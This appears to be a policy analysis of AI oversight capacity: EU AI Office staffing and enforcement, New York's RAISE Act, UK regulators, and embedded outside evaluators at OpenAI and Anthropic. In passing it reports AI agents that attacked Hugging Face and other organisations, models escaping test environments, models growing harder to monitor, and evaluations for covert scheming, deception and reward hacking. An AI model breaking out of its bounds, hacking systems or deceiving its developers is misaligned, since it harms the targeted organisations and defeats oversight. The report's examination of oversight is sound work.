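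The number of technical specialists is less certain. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That implies at least 20 or so technical staff in the unit, and other teams probably have some too.

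The office took a long time to fill its most important scientific jobs. It had no head of AI safety from June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission had still not chosen anyone the following May, despite receiving "dozens of applications" (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Both posts were therefore filled when the office began enforcement, but it had done most of its preparation without the advice of either scientist.

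Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in about autumn 2025, blamed the office's recruitment problems on low pay, slow procedures and nationality rules. The office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. The top of that range was about 60% of the ordinary US federal limit, though EU staff pay little tax. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates found other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces pressure to balance its 27 nationalities. UK AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical.

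The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for enforcement. These are probably the roughly 40 jobs for 2027 in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts depend on the 2027 budget, and some are for lawyers, paralegals and administrators. The contracts last one year at first, and the office can extend them to six years at most. That is a poor offer to a specialist with a permanent job, and the contracts of several people investigating a large company could end before the investigation does.

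If all 38 joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that they needed at least 200. The policy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts who can advise the office on difficult cases, but the office's staff still have to run those cases.

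### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is probably right, because he represents companies that develop these models and 29 August was a Saturday.

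The office sent some requests about safety to developers of the most advanced models, asking how they secured the models, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in its informal talks. A company that gives false, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

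The office was also looking into the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

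On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

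The Act may not cover these accidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questions whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test, and cites lawyers who say that an exemption for research puts testing outside the Act. Some duties do begin before release, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models. But OpenAI never planned to release the models that attacked Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, Europe's regulator may have no authority over the most serious accident of 2026, however many people it hires.

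The office also has trouble checking what companies tell it. In September the Commission said it was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, it has to rely heavily on the developers. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, campaigners and researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

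By early December, the office was not publicly known to have fined a developer of a general-purpose model or restricted a model. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court. The office also has political reasons for caution. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, Trump threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price". But Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

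### The missing national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on other AI systems, including many high-risk ones. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name one authority to supervise the market and another to oversee the bodies that certify products. Most states, including Germany, missed the deadline, according to Dataconomy's *Germany unprepared as EU AI Act enters enforcement phase* (2025), which cites a Commission official.

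By 17 June 2026, more than ten months later, only nine states had named both authorities, according to a tracker run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. Another 12 had made some progress, and six had named neither. At most nine states can have named both on time, unless a state later withdrew a choice.

A shortage of experts does not explain this well, because a government can name an authority before it hires anyone. Hamburg's data protection office, by contrast, began training staff to test complex AI systems before Germany had given it the job.

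### New York's RAISE Act

New York moved faster than the EU. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop frontier models to publish a safety framework and register with the state. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, currently every three months, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. New York could learn from these summaries about dangers that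 arise before a model reaches any customer.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department staff with knowledge of technology regulation and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and she promised more hires within months (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). The state has not said how many. The fees companies will pay under the law may protect the office from some of the budget trouble CAISI has had.

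DIGIT will also get help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced models and review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. That is more than five times CAISI's annual appropriation, although the $55 million is not an annual sum.

The state attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements, and she announced an AI enforcement unit in November. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At the revenue Anthropic reported in May 2026, it would take in $3 million in a little over half an hour, so bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

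A 72-hour deadline might not have led to an earlier warning of the Hugging Face attack. The 72 hours begin only when a company has reason to believe that a critical incident has occurred, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the signs that one of its teams had seen in May.

### Britain's existing regulators

In 2023 the British government chose to rely on existing regulators to regulate AI. In a white paper that March, it set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for each regulator to apply in its own field. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, for example, and the Information Commissioner with AI that uses personal data. In 2024 the government gave regulators £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI.

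This approach avoids years of negotiation over a new law, and the regulators know their industries well. The Information Commissioner's 2017 ruling on the Royal Free hospital shows that an old data protection law can apply to a new kind of project. But a frontier model has many uses, and none of these regulators is responsible for examining it before companies use it in a particular industry. The Labour government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law.

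| | European Union | New York | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees frontier models | EU AI Office | DIGIT and the attorney general | Existing regulators, by industry; UK AISI tests by agreement |
| Known staff | 72 in the compliance and safety teams, July 2026 | One full-time hire by September 2026, plus existing department staff | About 250 at UK AISI, August 2025 |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | Not among the announced penalties | None at UK AISI |
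| Largest fine under the frontier rules | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $3 million | No frontier rules |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2027 | Not applicable |

### Too few staff, too little will, or too much lobbying

One common explanation for slow regulation is that public bodies lack experts. More hiring would probably have shortened the delays at the AI Office, because a larger technical staff could have built the test environments earlier and checked companies' answers faster.

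More staff would not have changed most of the timetable, though. European legislators wrote the Act so that developers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them. The delay to the high-risk duties had more to do with expertise, since the Commission tied it to technical standards that were not ready. But standards committees write those standards, so extra staff at the AI Office would have helped only a little.

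Another explanation is that politicians chose not to act. This fits the United States best. Congress closed its own technology office, has not passed a law requiring review of frontier models, and has kept CAISI's budget small. The explanation also fits the EU member states that did not name an authority and Britain, where ministers decided against a new regulator. It does not fit the European Parliament or the New York legislature, which both passed laws.

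The third explanation is lobbying. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final Act does not treat them that way. Later that year, the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the underlying models, while French and German AI companies were also resisting those rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. That November, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

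This looks like strong evidence that lobbying worked, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. The Act's binding rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. The unfinished standards were also a real problem, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a standard that has not been written. Lobbying probably affected how the Commission responded, since the Commission could have kept the original date and offered a simpler temporary test.

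Amendments also weakened New York's law. The bill that the legislature passed would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state assembly and was running for Congress at the time, said its supporters had defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

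Hochul gave different reasons for the changes. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York's rules to match California's. But some changes made the law stricter. The original bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York also kept its 72-hour deadline, although California allows 15 days. Industry pressure may well explain the lower fines but cannot explain all the amendments.

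The three explanations also overlap. The AI Office is short of experts partly because politicians set its budget and pay scales, and companies that oppose strict rules have an interest in keeping the regulator small. Evidence from Europe and New York suggests that political choices and lobbying mostly determine what a law contains and when it takes effect. Staffing matters more afterwards, when regulators have to check whether companies are obeying the law.

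### The case for waiting, and how to write rules that can change

Waiting can prevent bad rules. If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within a year, the law would have had nothing specific about general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared several months later. Vague or badly aimed duties also cost companies money without making anyone safer, and large developers can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones. Part of Hochul's complaint about the RAISE Act was similar.

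But waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. The AI Office used its year without enforcement powers to collect information from developers and discuss their safety practices. A government with no right to that information may know little more after waiting than it did before. By then, as Collingridge warned, more businesses will depend on the technology and have more reason to fight any rule that restricts it.

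Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A duty to report accidents is a good example. If the reports turn out to be useless, the government can easily drop the duty, and if they reveal a pattern, it has evidence for a stricter rule. A ban on a whole class of models would be much harder to reverse, because companies might already have withdrawn products and dismissed staff.

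Legislators can also leave technical details to the regulator. The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold could become a poor guide if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing. The EU AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but the Commission can change it without a new law. However, companies can lobby a regulator as well as a parliament, and the regulator needs enough experts to know when the threshold is out of date.

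That makes early hiring important. The AI Office took 18 months to find a head of AI safety, and New York announced DIGIT's first full-time employee about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. A legislature could pay for the first technical staff from the day it passes a law, so that they can test current models and draft the detailed rules before it takes effect. It could also set a firm start date and a simple interim test that companies would have to meet if the technical standards are late.

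## Using outside evaluators and auditors

The EU AI Office still depends heavily on what developers tell it, and the US centre has little money and no authority of its own. In autumn 2026 the companies began offering another check by letting outside specialists work in their offices and publish their findings. These assessors can see much more than earlier outside testers could, but the companies choose them and negotiate what they may see.

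### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman called the commitment "a great idea" the same day and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

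The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed why access matters. Two people from METR and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

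### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and judge whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
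- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour.

If Apollo's team works full-time, it will spend about 500 person-days at OpenAI, compared with at most 18 on site for the three Hugging Face investigators.

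The scope of these assessments is narrow, however. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to less. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depends on the two organisations agreeing on what it will cover.

thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. If so, they could spend months there without learning whether a product had skipped its review or who had approved restarting a dangerous test. These were the main uncertainties about GPT-4 Turbo and the Hugging Face attack, respectively.

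Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks it looks like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but an organisation that helps correct a model's behaviour is not well placed to judge the result.

### Approved contacts and no Slack

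OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo's team may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message one another, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all.

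These limits could matter a great deal. OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's India test only through a chance conversation with an employee. Under Apollo's terms, an employee not on the approved list could not have had that conversation before OpenAI knew about it.

Employees also have reason to be cautious. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three have an obvious grievance, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*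 supports their main point, describing the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time", and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The claim about standards is mostly true, since Anthropic had written in September that there were none for what embedded evaluators should see. However, a published standard called AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to describe its own. Anthropic also offered much more than OpenAI despite the lack of a standard.

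OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment in early 2027, which is some evidence that outside evaluators will get deeper access. It would last about eight weeks and cover more models, as well as how test results affect release decisions. The two organizations have not settled the details.

### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can see it first and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI never intended to release the models that attacked Hugging Face.

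The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about restrictions on access or publication. The committee's members otherwise depend on management for most of what they know, so this direct contact may be one of the most useful terms in the agreement.

Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will list which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

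Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and equipment costs. This protects Transluce from the pressure a fee would create. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to invite it back, so Transluce could still lose access if it is too critical.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to the September pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, announced that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the details of the models' architecture.

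Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what it had to remove. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

Anthropic did not offer all of this at first. Reuters reported the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's bargaining power probably helped, since few other organisations could make the arrangement credible.

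Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest. It reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. SecureBio's own rules give it control over its analysis and wording and forbid it from accepting money that depends on the result. Those rules keep Anthropic from rewriting the review, but Anthropic can still block its publication.

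The largest partner is Accenture, a consulting company. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times what Congress gives the US testing centre. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may prefer not to alarm them.

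Anthropic has compared METR's role to the role of inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, and its access depends on Anthropic's continuing consent.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

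Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear whether officials will read the auditors' findings or only check that each company has hired an auditor by the end of the year.

OpenAI presents its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a six-week pilot and METR's much wider access to Anthropic both satisfy the accord, it does little to set a minimum. thezvi noted that OpenAI's announcement cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge.

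In November, Canada and five other countries made a similar agreement with ten AI companies, called the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found no clear means of enforcing the agreement.

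### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that SAFA would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. By early December it was not publicly known to have launched.

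SAFA would write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors, support outside testing before release, and define what the companies' voluntary safety promises require in practice. Its planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some of them reportedly think CAISI lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. They may well be right, but that is also a reason to give CAISI more money.

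Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government involved. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. If FINRA expels a broker, the broker loses the right to deal with the public. Without a law behind it, SAFA could not take away an AI company's right to do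 business, and the company could leave.

Nobody has reported who would pay for SAFA. FINRA gets most of its money from fees on the firms it supervises. If SAFA did the same, its three founders would probably provide most of its initial funding, because its planners do not expect it to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first.

The candidates to lead SAFA also show how few people do this work. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though the planners had not approached everyone on their list. If Barnes advised SAFA while it accredited auditors, she would need to stay out of any decision about METR.

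Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could shut out smaller developers, because it would decide which models are powerful enough to need an assessment. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

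### Audits required by law

A law can at least require a company to have an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. But in most audits required by law, including those of company accounts, the company still hires and pays the auditor. How well these audits work therefore depends largely on who may do them and what happens after a bad report.

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would license auditors so that developers could not hire unqualified ones. A developer would probably still choose and pay its auditor, and it could ignore the auditor's advice.

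Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the attorney general had approved. As an incentive, a certified developer would get a legal defence if someone sued it over harm from its model, and would lose that defence if it lost its certificate. A bad finding could therefore weaken a developer's position in court, but the incentive might also encourage developers to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill, would make auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but would not itself require any company to have an audit.

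Australia's plan is stricter but less developed. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, ministers announced on 10 November that frontier companies operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not published a draft law or decided which companies it would cover.

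Financial auditing rules offer a way to make paid auditors more independent. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of independent directors, not the managers, to hire a listed company's auditor. A public board inspects the auditors. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be for the Safety and Security Committee to choose the assessors and approve their terms.

The table puts the five questions from the opening section to the main arrangements.

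| Arrangement | Who appoints it? | What must come before it? | What is it told? | What happens when it says no? | Who outside learns of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Selected models and tests, and one large training run | Selected records; no Slack | OpenAI decides | The public, after redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Anthropic decides | The public; METR can dispute redactions |
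| White House accord | Each company | Safety controls | Depends on the company's terms | No legal consequence | Varies by company |
| SAFA, as planned | SAFA would accredit auditors | Models above a threshold it would set | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| SB 813, 2025 version | The developer, from bodies the attorney general approves | Models that developers volunteer | What the certifier requires | The developer loses its certificate and legal defence | The attorney general and the legislature |
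| Australia's plan | Undecided | Models of frontier companies operating there | Undecided | Undecided, though companies that break the rules face penalties | The government learns of incidents |

### Company responsibility, liability and consent

Meta holds that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Zuckerberg argues that AI companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. An outside evaluator can also give managers an excuse, since they can point to a favourable report after something goes wrong. Anthropic seems aware of this danger, because it has stressed that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had escaped from test environments, so the companies' existing incentives were not enough to prevent such failures.

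Huang considers AI safety an engineering problem for the companies to solve. According to Tom's Hardware, he has pointed to the civil and criminal liability they face if their agents cause harm, and said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". California is now testing liability as a remedy. It sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A large judgment could change how OpenAI behaves.

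Liability works slowly, however, and depends on somebody knowing what happened. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it disclosed the breach. The OpenAI agent got into the Australian website in June, but the prime minister did not disclose this until late September, and his government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A court or an official deciding whether to close a laboratory would need the kind of evidence that a good embedded assessor could collect. Huang's remedies and outside evaluation therefore work better together. Meta and Nvidia both signed the accord, so their leaders have accepted outside auditors, at least in principle.

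Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's assessors are too weak because the company has the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors' own published terms largely support the criticism. Elon Musk has proposed that competing companies test one another's models, which would provide expert reviewers the developer doesn't pay. But those reviewers would benefit from delaying a competitor and would see its trade secrets.

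A public body could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a fund that the companies finance. No company could then choose a lenient evaluator or dismiss a harsh one. If each of the accord's six signatories contributed $10 million a year, the fund would have $60 million, or six times CAISI's appropriation. A law would have to require the contributions, because otherwise a company that expected a bad report could stop paying.
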